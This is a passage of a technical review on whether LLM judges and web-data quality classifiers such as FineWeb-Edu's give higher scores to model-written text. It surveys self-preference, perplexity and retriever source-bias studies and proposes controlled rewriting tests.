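The first well-known explanation for self-preference was that a model recognises its own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles. They then showed each model pairs of summaries and asked which one it had written and, separately, which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. When they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further to recognise their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries rose roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, showed the same relationship. Panickssery and colleagues present this as evidence, but not proof, that self-recognition causes self-preference.

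Self-recognition can't explain why Mixtral would choose GPT-4's product listings over a person's. Żatuchin also lists two later studies, by Davidson and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues, that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. One of Panickssery and colleagues' own results fits a shared taste better. In the paired test, Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so it may have detected a style that all the models shared.

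Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that models favour predictable text, which has low perplexity. This explanation would also apply to other models' text. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people see two chatbots' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. When voters preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 as a judge agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When voters preferred the other answer, GPT-4 agreed only 42.5% of the time. They measure self-preference as the difference between these rates, which was 0.520 for GPT-4, the highest of the eight models they tested.

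To look for the cause, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often the model and human voters chose the first answer in each group. Four of the six open models favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For most of the models, this tendency was about the same whether or not one of the answers was the model's own. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, added later, also responded to perplexity more than people did.

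If this holds for web pages, models would favour any text that they can easily predict. Conventional human writing such as encyclopaedia entries should benefit, and so should model-written pages, since language models learn from much the same text and tend to produce similar prose. Unusual human prose would be rated lower. The evidence is still indirect. Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, so they could not test the explanation on it. Every answer in their data came from a chatbot, and they did not change a text's perplexity to see whether its rating changed.

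Two other experiments did change the style. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which Żatuchin reviews, Zhi-Yuan Chen, Wang and colleagues rewrote both answers in a pair in the same style, and self-preference fell by a third to a half. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), language models reviewed research papers. The average score of a set of human-written papers rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after a language model polished 40% of the text. Polishing also moved most of the papers' linguistic features, such as word and sentence length, towards those of model-written papers. The rise in score was small, but the research itself presumably did not change.

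The model-written papers in *LLM-REVal* also had more varied vocabulary than the human ones, measured by the proportion of distinct words and phrases in each paper. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply prefer predictable text, but the model-written papers were shorter, and that proportion tends to be higher in shorter texts.

Authorship labels also affect ratings, but they can hardly explain what Laurito and colleagues found, because their selectors saw no labels. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To remove differences in style, they had each model choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions. The models rated these selections from 1 to 7, one at a time and without authorship labels. Seven of the ten gave their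 own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that had put at least 81% of their ratings for every quality on two neighbouring scores. After these changes, the difference between models' ratings of their own and others' selections was 0.003 points.

Next they labelled selections of matched quality as "your own selection" or "another language model". Ratings were 0.43 points higher under the first label than under the second, regardless of the selection's actual source. When they repeated this with research proposals, the effect was smaller, raising scores for novelty but lowering them for feasibility.

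Chae and colleagues take the first result as evidence against the familiarity explanation. Each model had its own recognisable pattern of choices, so its own selections should have been the most familiar to it, yet it did not favour them. But Wataoka and colleagues' explanation is about wording, and every selection here used sentences from the same list. The result is at least as consistent with a preference that depends on style and disappears when models choose from supplied sentences instead of writing their own.

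FineWeb-Edu's annotator receives a page's text without a label, so these effects should rarely change its ratings. The exceptions would be pages that state their origin, for instance in a note that an AI system wrote the article. Even then, it isn't clear whether the note would raise or lower the rating. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude rated texts on chess 0.77 points higher when they carried a rival model's label, while Gemini rated texts on another subject 0.28 points lower under a rival's label.

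### Is the preference deserved?

Models may choose model-written text because it is better, and much of the evidence from tasks with right answers supports this. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. The models that solved more problems judged more accurately and chose their own answers more often. In mathematics, for example, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was right 97% of the time.

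When Qwen's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time in general knowledge. Stronger models made this mistake more often than weaker ones, although they gave fewer wrong answers. Longer reasoning before judging made the mistake less common.

This bears on annotation only indirectly, since Llama wrote few if any of the pages it rated. But a model that overlooks its own errors will probably overlook the same errors in text by a similar model, so it could rate a model-written page containing them as if it were correct. FineWeb-Edu's rubric doesn't cover accuracy anyway. The short explanation that Llama writes before each score may help a little, although Chen and colleagues tested much longer reasoning, on problems where reasoning could establish the right answer.

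Explanatory prose has no correct answer to check ratings against, so the usual test is whether people share the models' preference. They clearly did not for products, but they partly did for paper abstracts, which are closer to what a quality classifier looks for. In their 2024 version, Laurito and colleagues had research assistants judge the pairs, with the option of stating no preference. Excluding those answers, the assistants chose GPT-4's abstracts 65% of the time and GPT-3.5's 53%. Llama 3 chose them 82% and 54% of the time, so it favoured GPT-4's abstracts much more than the assistants did and GPT-3.5's about as much. Laurito and colleagues call the result for abstracts inconclusive and allow that the models may be better at writing them. The sample of human judgments was small, and they describe it as preliminary.

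*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports a similar split among human raters who compared scientific passages with a language model's paraphrases. On average, they found the paraphrases moderately clearer and more exciting. They disagreed about which version was more trustworthy and authentic, and they preferred the original for a substantial part of the texts. Most also guessed, without being sure, which version came from a model, so their answers may partly reflect their opinion of model-written text.

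FineWeb-Edu's rubric rewards coherence and clarity, so a fair human rater would probably also score many model-written explanations somewhat higher than human-written ones on the same subject. Llama's preference would then be a bias only to the extent that it exceeds the human preference. Measuring that excess requires people and a model to score the same texts under the same rubric.

### Scoring one text at a time

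A forced choice can make a slight preference look strong. If a judge consistently finds the model's version of each page a tenth of a point better than the human version on a five-point scale, it will choose the model's version every time. If it instead scores each version separately in whole numbers, most pairs will tie. A 90% win rate therefore shows how consistent a preference is, but not how large it is.

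Panickssery and colleagues measured self-preference both ways. For single texts, they gave the judge an article and one summary and had it rate the summary from 1 to 5. They calculated the score from the probabilities the model assigned to each number, so scores could be fractions. They then divided the judge's score for its own summary by the sum of its scores for that summary and the other one, so 0.5 means no preference. The table gives their figures for each model's own summaries against the human ones. The last column converts these into a gap in points, assuming the model gave its own summary a 4.

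| Judge | News articles | Ratio for own summary against human | Human score if own is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | XSUM | 0.596 | about 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | CNN | 0.536 | about 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | XSUM | 0.528 | about 3.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | CNN | 0.516 | about 3.8 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | XSUM | 0.501 | about 4.0 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | CNN | 0.502 | about 4.0 |

(The figures for CNN come from a table whose caption seems to be a slip, since it describes a different measurement.)

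GPT-4's gaps are worth between half a point and more than a point, though the figures look close to neutral on this scale. Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings of the summaries, so some of GPT-4's gap may reflect real differences in quality. Llama 2 rated every source almost identically, but that may not hold for FineWeb-Edu's annotator, a Llama model ten times larger and a generation newer. Llama 2 may also have scored every source alike because it couldn't judge them. In the paired test, it reversed its choice 89% of the time when the order of the summaries changed, so its choices there hardly depended on the summaries.

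Rubrics might be expected to reduce the problem by giving the judge definite criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared three ways of judging: choosing between two texts, giving one text an overall score, and marking one text against a list of yes-or-no criteria. They began with tasks where a program can check every criterion, such as an instruction to use no commas. This let them count how often a judge wrongly marked a criterion as met, and compare that rate for the judge's own output with the rate for unrelated models:

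$$R(J) = \frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over unrelated models } G}$$

*O*(*J*, *G*) is the rate at which judge *J* passes text by model *G* on criteria that the text fails. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

Judges showed far stronger self-preference when choosing between two texts than when scoring one. Among the single-text methods, marking against a rubric did about as badly as giving an overall score. With a rubric, self-preference ratios on the instruction-following tasks ran from 0.98 to 1.47, where a ratio above 1 means a judge favoured its own answers, and only two of the 12 judges were clearly above 1. On programming tasks, most judges were clearly above 1, and GPT-5's ratio was about 20, partly because it very rarely passed other models' faulty code. The two Llama 4 models had ratios of 1.17 and 1.34 on code but 0.80 and 0.71 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark,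 where they were stricter with their own answers.

On HealthBench, where a majority vote of five judges stood in for the correct answer, Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy. FineWeb-Edu's upper points depend partly on how clearly a page reads, which is closer to communication. Its annotation prompt also falls somewhere between two of their methods, because Llama considers several criteria but returns only a total. Language models wrote all the texts in their experiments, so the results can show how much a judge favours its own output when it scores single texts, but not how much it favours model-written text over human writing. Żatuchin's analysis suggests that the second preference is much larger than the first in paired choices.

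Two studies from 2026 compare human and model-written texts under a rubric, with people scoring the same material. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a language model rated stories on 11 qualities, including originality and fluency, with no indication of who had written them. The people could hardly distinguish the two groups, and rated the model-written stories significantly higher on only two qualities, authenticity and elaboration. The model's scores differed significantly from the people's on all 11. On six, the model gave every model-written story full marks, although the stories came from several models. This resembles Żatuchin's finding from paired choices that the preference extends to other models' text.

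The other study, *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), describes a rubric for written feedback to students from teaching assistants and a language model. The model acting as judge scored the teaching assistants' feedback lower than human raters did, and the model-written feedback higher. It underrated the teaching assistants mainly on acknowledging the student's work and on guidance. Feedback to students is different from a web page, but of the tasks in these studies, rating it is the closest to judging educational value.

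Neither study shows how large the effect is for FineWeb-Edu. Creative stories are very different from school-level explanations. A judge whose scores bunch at the maximum would be useless for sorting web pages, but Llama almost never gave a page the top score. The studies also used competent writing by people who were trying to do the task well, whereas Llama rated a random sample of the web.

A small effect could still change which pages pass. Llama gave a 3 or more to about 9% of the pages in Hugging Face's test set, and a 2 to at least a fifth of them. Suppose each rating is a finer judgment rounded to a whole number, and the judgments behind the 2s are spread evenly between 1.5 and 2.5. If a model-written style adds a tenth of a point, a tenth of the model-written pages that would have been rated 2 move up to a 3. Their pass rate would rise from about 9% to 11%, a relative gain of more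 than a fifth. An even spread probably exaggerates this, since higher ratings are rarer and fewer pages are likely to sit just below the boundary. But a tenth of a point is much less than the gaps in GPT-4's ratings of news summaries, and a check of average scores on a few hundred pages could easily miss it.

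## Does the text-search model inside the classifier also favour model-written text?

FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores text using embeddings from Arctic-Embed, Snowflake's search model. Penedo and colleagues kept Arctic-Embed frozen and fitted fewer than 800 weights to Llama's ratings, so the classifier can learn to score a model-written style higher or lower only if the embeddings already contain information about that style.

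Training the whole model would let it learn new features from the ratings. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), which describes a classifier for single lines of web text, reports that training only the last layer on top of a frozen model did worse in preliminary tests. FineWeb-Edu's classifier keeps Arctic-Embed frozen, so it depends heavily on the features Arctic-Embed learned when Snowflake trained it to match search queries with passages that answer them. Researchers have found that many such models rank model-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, a tendency they call source bias.

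### Perplexity as the suspected cause

A search model embeds the query and each passage, then ranks the passages by how well their embeddings match the query's, usually by dot product. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, argue that these models give higher relevance scores to predictable text. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents from three search datasets at several temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Lower temperatures gave text with lower perplexity, meaning it was more predictable to BERT, an older language model on which many search models are built. ANCE, one such search model, gave these versions higher scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 in all three datasets, although human annotators found little difference in quality between the versions.

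Rewriting can still change a document's meaning slightly, so Wang and colleagues also used two-stage regression, a method for estimating causal effects when other factors interfere. They predicted each document's perplexity from its source alone (human or model), then estimated how the relevance score changes with that predicted perplexity. Across six search models and three datasets, lower perplexity went with higher scores in 16 of the 18 estimates, and ten of those 16 were statistically significant.

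The regression is weaker evidence of a cause than it looks. When the first stage has a single yes-or-no variable, and each regression includes a constant, the estimate reduces to a ratio of two differences in averages:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\bar{R}_{\text{model}} - \bar{R}_{\text{human}}}{\bar{P}_{\text{model}} - \bar{P}_{\text{human}}}$$

Here *R* is the relevance score and *P* is the perplexity. The numerator is the source bias itself, so the method attributes the whole bias to perplexity, even if the rewritten documents score higher because they are shorter or put the answer first. The formula is valid only if rewriting affects the score through perplexity alone, which Wang and colleagues assume in their causal diagram.

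They also offer a mathematical explanation. BERT learns to fill in missing words before anyone trains it for search. Under simplifying assumptions, the gradients of the two training objectives with respect to a document's embedding *e* are proportional, entry by entry:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{search}}}{\partial e} = K \odot \frac{\partial L_{\text{words}}}{\partial e}, \qquad K > 0$$

A change in the embedding that makes the words easier to predict would then also raise the relevance score. The derivation assumes that the model averages the vectors of all the words in a document. *Arctic-Embed* (Merrick, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the vector of one special token instead, so the result doesn't directly apply to FineWeb-Edu's embedding.

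### Training data as the cause

Most of the search models in these experiments had already been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries paired with relevant passages. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested four models before and after this training. They also trained each model on human-written text from the test collection, and on Llama 2's rewrite of the same text. The two test collections were SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with research abstracts, and NQ320K, which pairs questions with Wikipedia text.

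Their measure is based on NDCG, a standard score for search accuracy that gives more weight to relevant results near the top. They calculated NDCG once counting only human passages as relevant and once counting only model-written ones, then expressed the difference as a percentage of the average of the two. (Their printed formula omits a factor of two, but their figures include it.) The scale runs from −200, if the search model finds only model-written passages, to +200, if it finds only human ones. The table gives the figures for the top-ranked result.

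| Search model and test set | Before relevance training | After MS MARCO | After human text from the test collection | After Llama 2's version of that text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, SciFact | +19.9 | −25.5 | −16.5 | −57.1 |
| Contriever, NQ320K | +17.7 | −22.6 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
| E5, SciFact | −117.2 | −37.7 | −10.0 | −16.7 |
| E5, NQ320K | +51.0 | −17.2 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| AugTriever (TQGen+), SciFact | −11.3 | −75.9 | +17.1 | −24.5 |
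| AugTriever (TQGen+), NQ320K | −95.6 | +7.4 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
| AugTriever (Hybrid All), SciFact | +8.4 | −71.4 | −10.2 | −54.8 |
| AugTriever (Hybrid All), NQ320K | −91.3 | −5.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

Xion and Nejdl conclude that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards model-written text, but three of their eight results moved towards human text, because they had favoured model-written text more strongly before the training. After it, seven of the eight favour model-written text. The AugTriever models also got much worse at search, with TQGen+'s score for human passages on SciFact falling from 21.7 to 3.0. The training may have damaged these models, so their figures deserve less weight.

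After training on human-written NQ320K text, all four models favoured human passages. Xion and Nejdl suggest that a model learns the style of its training text. The training queries probably also pointed to many of the documents the models later searched. If so, familiarity with those documents could explain part of the result.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, ran a much wider comparison, with 13 search models and 14 datasets in which Llama 2 had rewritten each human passage. For the top five results of each query, they subtracted the model-written share from the human share, giving higher ranks more weight. The measure runs from −1, when all five are model-written, to +1, when all five are human. If model-written passages took the first, third and fifth places and human passages took the other two, it would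 be about −0.28.

The five models trained mainly for relevance favoured model-written text on all 14 datasets, with averages between −0.10 and −0.12. The five general-purpose embedding models and the three models without relevance training gave mixed results. Because Llama 2's versions were mostly shorter than the originals, Huang and colleagues repeated the test with longer rewrites. In that test, the bias of the relevance-trained models shrank, often by a lot, but remained on most datasets.

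They trace the bias to a side effect of how search models are trained. A model sees a query with a relevant passage (a positive) and other passages (negatives), and learns to score the positive higher. In MS MARCO, the positives are somewhat more predictable than the rest of the collection, and Llama 2's rewrites are more predictable than the human originals. A model that learns to associate predictability with relevance will therefore tend to favour the rewrites, even if it never saw model-written text in training.

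To test this, Huang and colleagues trained BERT on MS MARCO and changed only the negatives. When the negatives were positives from other queries, so that positives and negatives came from the same pool, the average bias was −0.023. Adding one hard negative (a passage that looks relevant but isn't labelled as relevant) for each query gave −0.097, and using only hard negatives gave −0.109. The model trained without hard negatives was also slightly worse at search. As they acknowledge, changing the negatives also changes how difficult the task is, so the experiment can't completely isolate the effect of fluency.

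### Where the studies disagree

Wang and colleagues consider perplexity the cause of source bias, but Xion and Nejdl found that it explains almost none of the bias. They measured perplexity with each search model's own encoder by reattaching BERT's word-prediction layer, then counted how often the passage with lower perplexity in a pair also got the higher relevance score. The rate stayed close to the 50% expected by chance, and for Contriever on SciFact it was only 42.2%.

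Part of the disagreement comes from what they measured. Wang and colleagues compared averages over many documents, and a weak tendency can produce a strong correlation between averages while hardly affecting any single pair. Their account also fitted Contriever poorly, with a significant effect in only one of three datasets. A weakness of Xion and Nejdl's method is that training for search may change the encoder so much that BERT's old word-prediction layer no longer works properly with it.

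Huang and colleagues' figures fall in between. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, more predictable text got higher scores, but the correlation between perplexity and score was only −0.02 to −0.03. Perplexity would then account for at most about a tenth of a percent of the variation in scores. They treat perplexity as one example of a surface feature that distinguishes positives from negatives, and say there may be many others.

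The NQ320K result is harder to fit into their explanation. In nearly every dataset they could check, positives were more predictable than negatives, so training on relevance should generally push models towards model-written text. Xion and Nejdl found the opposite with NQ320K. They don't mention using hard negatives in training. If they used none, Huang and colleagues' account would predict a weak bias, but not a strong preference for human text. It seems safe to conclude that the training data can push a search model either way, and that MS MARCO usually pushes it towards model-written text.

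### How Arctic-Embed compares

None of the three studies tested Arctic-Embed. FineWeb-Edu's classifier uses its medium-sized version, which starts from E5 as it was before relevance training. Both 2026 studies tested that starting model. Merrick and colleagues then trained it in two rounds, much as E5, BGE and GTE were trained. The table averages Huang and colleagues' results for these related models over the 14 datasets they used.

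| Search model | Average bias (negative favours model-written text) | Datasets on which it favoured model-written text |
|---|---|---|
| E5 before relevance training | −0.020 | 8 |
| The same model after MS MARCO | −0.107 | 13 |
| E5 as released | +0.007 | 4 |
| BGE | −0.013 | 7 |
| GTE | −0.072 | 13 |

Models with similar recipes can evidently end up with quite different preferences, so Arctic-Embed's can't be read off from its relatives.

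Its training data doesn't settle the question either. In the first round, Merrick and colleagues used 308 million pairs, with other queries' documents as negatives, which was the setting with the least bias in Huang and colleagues' experiment. In the second, they used about a million queries, each with one positive, ten hard negatives and no other negatives, which was the setting with the most bias. But the second round also included Natural Questions, the source of the NQ320K data that moved Xion and Nejdl's models towards human text, and MS MARCO is not among the fine-tuning sources that Merrick and colleagues list. Their mining algorithm also allows the negatives to come from the same quality-filtered documents as the positives. If it worked that way in practice, positives and negatives would differ less in fluency than they do in MS MARCO, and the model would have less reason to associate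 fluency with relevance.

### From ranking passages to scoring pages

Even a precise figure for Arctic-Embed's source bias wouldn't show how FineWeb-Edu's classifier treats model-written pages. Let *δ* be the difference between the embeddings of a model-written page and a human page with the same content. For a query with embedding *q*, the search model's preference for the model-written page is

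$$q \cdot \delta$$

while the classifier's preference is

$$w \cdot \delta$$

where *w* again stands for the classifier's weights. The two can have opposite signs. A search model could rank model-written pages higher for most queries while *w* points in a direction that ignores the difference or penalises it.

BCE, one of the general-purpose models that Huang and colleagues tested, favoured human passages on 12 of the 14 datasets. Its embeddings must therefore differ between human and model-written text, and a classifier built on them could still learn to prefer the model-written kind. Whether the classifier does so depends less on the direction of the search model's bias than on whether the embeddings separate the two kinds of text and whether training on Llama's ratings leads the classifier to use that difference.

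Huang and colleagues have evidence on the first of these conditions, mostly from relevance-trained models. They calculated *δ* for many pairs of passages and found that it tended to point the same way across datasets and search models. The tendency is modest for any single passage. In one dataset, the average cosine similarity between a passage's *δ* and the common direction was 0.15, where 1 is perfect alignment, and one passage's *δ* pointed the other way, at −0.22. Random directions in a space of that size would typically give values within about 0.04 of zero.

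Removing the common direction from the passage embeddings cut the average bias of the five relevance-trained models to between 13% and 68% of its original size. The direction was estimated from other datasets, so the result didn't depend on having seen the test passages. Much of the bias therefore lay along a single direction in the embedding space, and a linear layer like FineWeb-Edu's can use this sort of feature.

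The evidence on the second condition is indirect. Because the rubric requires coherence from the third point up, highly rated pages are probably more fluent on average, as MS MARCO's positives are compared with its other passages. If model-written pages differ from human ones partly in the same direction, *w* would favour them even though no one rewarded model authorship. But highly rated pages also differ from the rest in subject, which the embedding represents strongly. Fluency would get weight only for what it adds to the prediction beyond subject, which may be very little.

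### A direct test

Because Hugging Face published the classifier, anyone could measure *w* · *δ* directly. A researcher would collect human-written explanatory pages and have several language models rewrite each one, keeping the facts and approximate length the same. The classifier would then score every version, and the average score difference between the rewrites and their originals would be its preference for model-written text. Scoring a third version, rewritten by a human editor, would show whether any careful rewriting raises the score.

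A rewrite can move an important paragraph past the classifier's 512-token limit. The simplest solution is to use pages short enough to fit. For longer texts, *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) describes scoring each 512-token chunk and averaging the results. This reflects the whole page more fairly, but it differs from the method Hugging Face used to build FineWeb-Edu, so a thorough test would report scores from both methods.

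The test would need about 800 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an average preference of 0.05 points, assuming the difference within pairs has a standard deviation of half a point. Scoring them would take seconds on an H100. The researcher should also count how many pairs have scores on opposite sides of the 2.5 cut-off.

Having Llama rate the same pairs with Hugging Face's original prompt would help show where any preference comes from. If Llama rated both versions equally and the classifier still scored the model-written one higher, the preference would come from the embedding and the fitted weights. If Llama rated the model-written version higher and the classifier didn't, the frozen embedding would have kept the classifier from learning Llama's bias.

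## Do quality classifiers give model-written pages higher scores?

A direct test would run an AI-text detector and an educational classifier on the same real web pages, then compare the classifier's scores for the pages the detector flags with its scores for the rest. No study seems to have done this. The closest evidence is an experiment much like the rewriting test described above, in which one language model rewrote real pages and three classifiers scored both versions.

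### Rewriting web pages in the style of Wikipedia

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages to imitate Wikipedia articles. Their prompt told Qwen to keep all the facts, names and dates, add nothing new, change only the style and formatting, and stay within 10% of the original length. They scored the original and rewritten pages with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two Nemotron-CC classifiers from NemoCurator, Nvidia's data-filtering toolkit. One of the Nemotron-CC classifiers was trained on Mixtral's ratings and the other on Nemotron's.

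| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Rise | Low-scoring pages that passed a threshold of 3 after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 | just over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 | 5% |

The last column covers pages that originally scored 2 or less. For FineWeb-Edu, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz give 6% in the body of the paper, but in the abstract they write that the classifier would reverse its decision for about 7% of pages. They don't explain the difference, but the larger figure may include pages that originally scored between 2 and 3.

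Either figure is large compared with the classifier's normal pass rate. FineWeb-Edu keeps about 8% of FineWeb, so another 6% would bring the pass rate to about 14%. The true rate would be somewhat lower, because some pages that originally passed must have fallen below the threshold after rewriting, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz don't count these.

Scores rose on average, but the change varied widely between pages. One example is a first-person review of a cup of tea, with notes on steeping times and chocolate chips. Its score rose from 0.52 to 2.76 when Qwen rewrote it as a report that begins "A user recently prepared a cup of tea". The effective cut-off is about 2.5, so the rewritten review would enter FineWeb-Edu, although it has nothing to do with any school curriculum. A blog post inviting readers to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, which is still below the cut-off. A teaching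 resource on binary code fell from 4.17 to 4.15. Three examples can't establish a pattern, but it would make sense if pages that already read like teaching material had little to gain.

The effect of rewriting therefore depends on the threshold as well as the average rise in score. Scores from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose least on average, yet about 1% of the rewritten pages passed even a threshold of 4. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz consider it the most robust of the three classifiers on average but the worst in practice, because it was the least effective at rejecting pages that rewriting had pushed to the top of the scale.

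All three classifiers use Arctic-Embed and give the original pages almost the same average score, so the difference between a rise of 0.30 and one of 0.43 probably comes from the annotators' ratings. In the notation used earlier, *δ* is the same for all three classifiers and only *w* differs. Replacing Llama with another annotator made the rise larger. Self-preference in the strict sense can't explain the rise, because Qwen wrote the new versions and had no part in the ratings. The result fits Żatuchin's finding that models favour each other's prose, but it would also fit annotators that simply reward an encyclopaedic style.

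The rise also holds across subjects. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz used another Nvidia classifier to sort FineWeb into 26 subject areas, took 20,000 pages from each and repeated the test with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Rewriting raised the average score in all 26. In "Books and Literature", roughly three quarters of the rewritten pages scored near or above the median for the originals. Science pages were among the highest scorers, as expected from the rubric. Because each rewritten page keeps its subject, the classifier's preference for certain subjects can't explain the rise.

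### Three changes in one rewrite

Qwen may have raised the scores by removing clutter, by adopting an encyclopaedic style, or simply because the new text had the habits of a language model. The experiment measures these together. Suppose *s*<sub>0</sub> is the score of the original page, *s*<sub>c</sub> its score after someone has deleted only the clutter, *s*<sub>h</sub> the score of a human editor's Wikipedia-style version and *s*<sub>m</sub> the score of Qwen's version. Then

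$$s_m - s_0 = (s_c - s_0) + (s_h - s_c) + (s_m - s_h)$$

The terms on the right are, in order, the effects of clutter removal, style, and model authorship. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz measured only the left side, which averages 0.30 for FineWeb-Edu. The effect of model authorship could be most of that, zero, or negative.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's examples suggest that style affects the score more than clutter does. The tea review contained no adverts or menus, yet its score rose by more than two points when Qwen added a heading, changed the first person to the third and rewrote the text in full, neutral sentences. FineWeb's text extraction had also removed much of the clutter before the experiment. But the researchers chose these examples to illustrate their point, and the result may differ for pages with a lot of boilerplate.

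Rewriting could also raise a score by moving text into the 512 tokens that the classifier reads. Wikipedia articles state their subject at the start, so if a page opened with an anecdote and explained its subject later, Qwen's version may have moved the explanation forward. A human editor following the same instructions would do this too.

Qwen didn't follow its instructions perfectly. For example, its version of the binary-code page ends with a new paragraph recommending the resource to educators. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces errors and noise, and they treat their figures as approximate.

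The missing control is a human rewrite, as suggested earlier for a direct test of the classifier. Editors would receive the same pages and instructions as Qwen. If the editors' versions gained as many points as Qwen's, the classifier would be giving higher scores to encyclopaedic prose regardless of who wrote it. Any extra gain for Qwen's versions would be the effect of model authorship. Under the same assumptions as in that test, about 200 pages would give an 80% chance of detecting an authorship effect of 0.1 points. At half an hour a page, that is 100 hours of editing, which would cost much less than training a model.

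As a partial control that needs no editors, a researcher could use the same prompt to have Qwen rewrite Wikipedia articles from before ChatGPT's release. These articles already have the style and contain little clutter, so most of any rise in score would have to come from the model's habits of wording. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's prompt and code are public, so this would take a few days at most.

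Whether a classifier favours model authorship or just a style common in model writing matters mainly for human authors. Chatbots usually explain things in neutral, orderly, impersonal prose with headings, so a classifier that rewards that style will favour their explanations even if authorship itself has no effect. Textbook and encyclopaedia writers would get the same advantage, while people who explain things informally, such as bloggers and forum users, would score lower.

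### Do people agree with the higher scores?

A rewritten page would deserve a higher score if it really were better for teaching. In a small study by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, master's students from a language-processing course rated 100 documents using Hugging Face's original prompt, with three students per document. The students' scores were on average 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly newer version of FineWeb-Edu's annotator. The researchers conclude that much of the classifiers' weakness comes from the language model's ratings.

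That figure probably overstates how generously Llama scores ordinary pages, because the 100 documents were not a random sample. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz took the pages whose classifier scores differed most between the original and rewritten versions, then chose documents spread evenly over Llama's possible scores. An even spread from 0 to 5 averages 2.5, whereas random web pages average about 1.2 on the classifiers' scale. Some pages get a high score partly because Llama overrated them, and a sample with so many high scores will contain unusually many of these pages.

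By a rough calculation, selection alone could produce about half of the reported gap. Suppose human and Llama scores both averaged 1.2 over all web pages, and human scores rose by 0.7 points for every point in Llama's. The expected human average for the sample would then be 1.2 + 0.7 × (2.5 − 1.2), or about 2.1, which is 0.4 points below Llama's 2.5. The slope of 0.7 is invented, and selection would explain more of the gap if the slope were lower.

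Even a real gap of 0.77 points might not affect which pages enter a corpus. If Llama overrated every page by the same amount, developers could raise their threshold by that amount and keep the same pages. They already choose thresholds by training test models, which would correct for a uniform gap even if nobody noticed it. The gap would favour model-written text only if Llama overrated it more than human writing. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz report one average for the whole set, so their figure doesn't show whether Llama treated the two differently. They could test this by having the students rate both versions of each page and comparing the rise in human scores with the rise in Llama's.

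### When models write in other styles

If authorship itself raised scores, model-written text should score better than human text even when the model isn't writing like an encyclopaedia. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, provide a test of this with YouTube comments. They collected human comments from mid-2018 to mid-2019, before models could have written them, and had 35 language models write comments of similar length on the same videos. In some settings they also gave the models a theme, such as a technical comparison. Single comments are too short to resemble web pages, so they joined comments on the same video into longer documents.

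They then scored the documents with the NemoCurator Nemotron classifier, one of the three that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz used. The human-written and model-written documents had similar distributions of educational scores, with most scores at the low end of the scale.

The classifier may be responding to the style of the text. The models were imitating commenters, so they didn't write the neutral, orderly prose that raised the scores of Qwen's rewrites. A weaker explanation is that comments contain so little of educational value that all of them score near the bottom. That can't be the only reason, because the tea review had no more educational value than a typical comment and still gained more than two points, though with a different classifier.

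The comparison has weaknesses. Tripto and colleagues aimed for documents of about 200 words in most settings but only 40 words when the models were given a theme, so the texts differ in length as well as authorship. Comments joined into one document are disjointed whoever wrote them, which makes differences in fluency harder to see. Two score distributions can also look alike but differ by a tenth of a point, which could change pass rates near a threshold.

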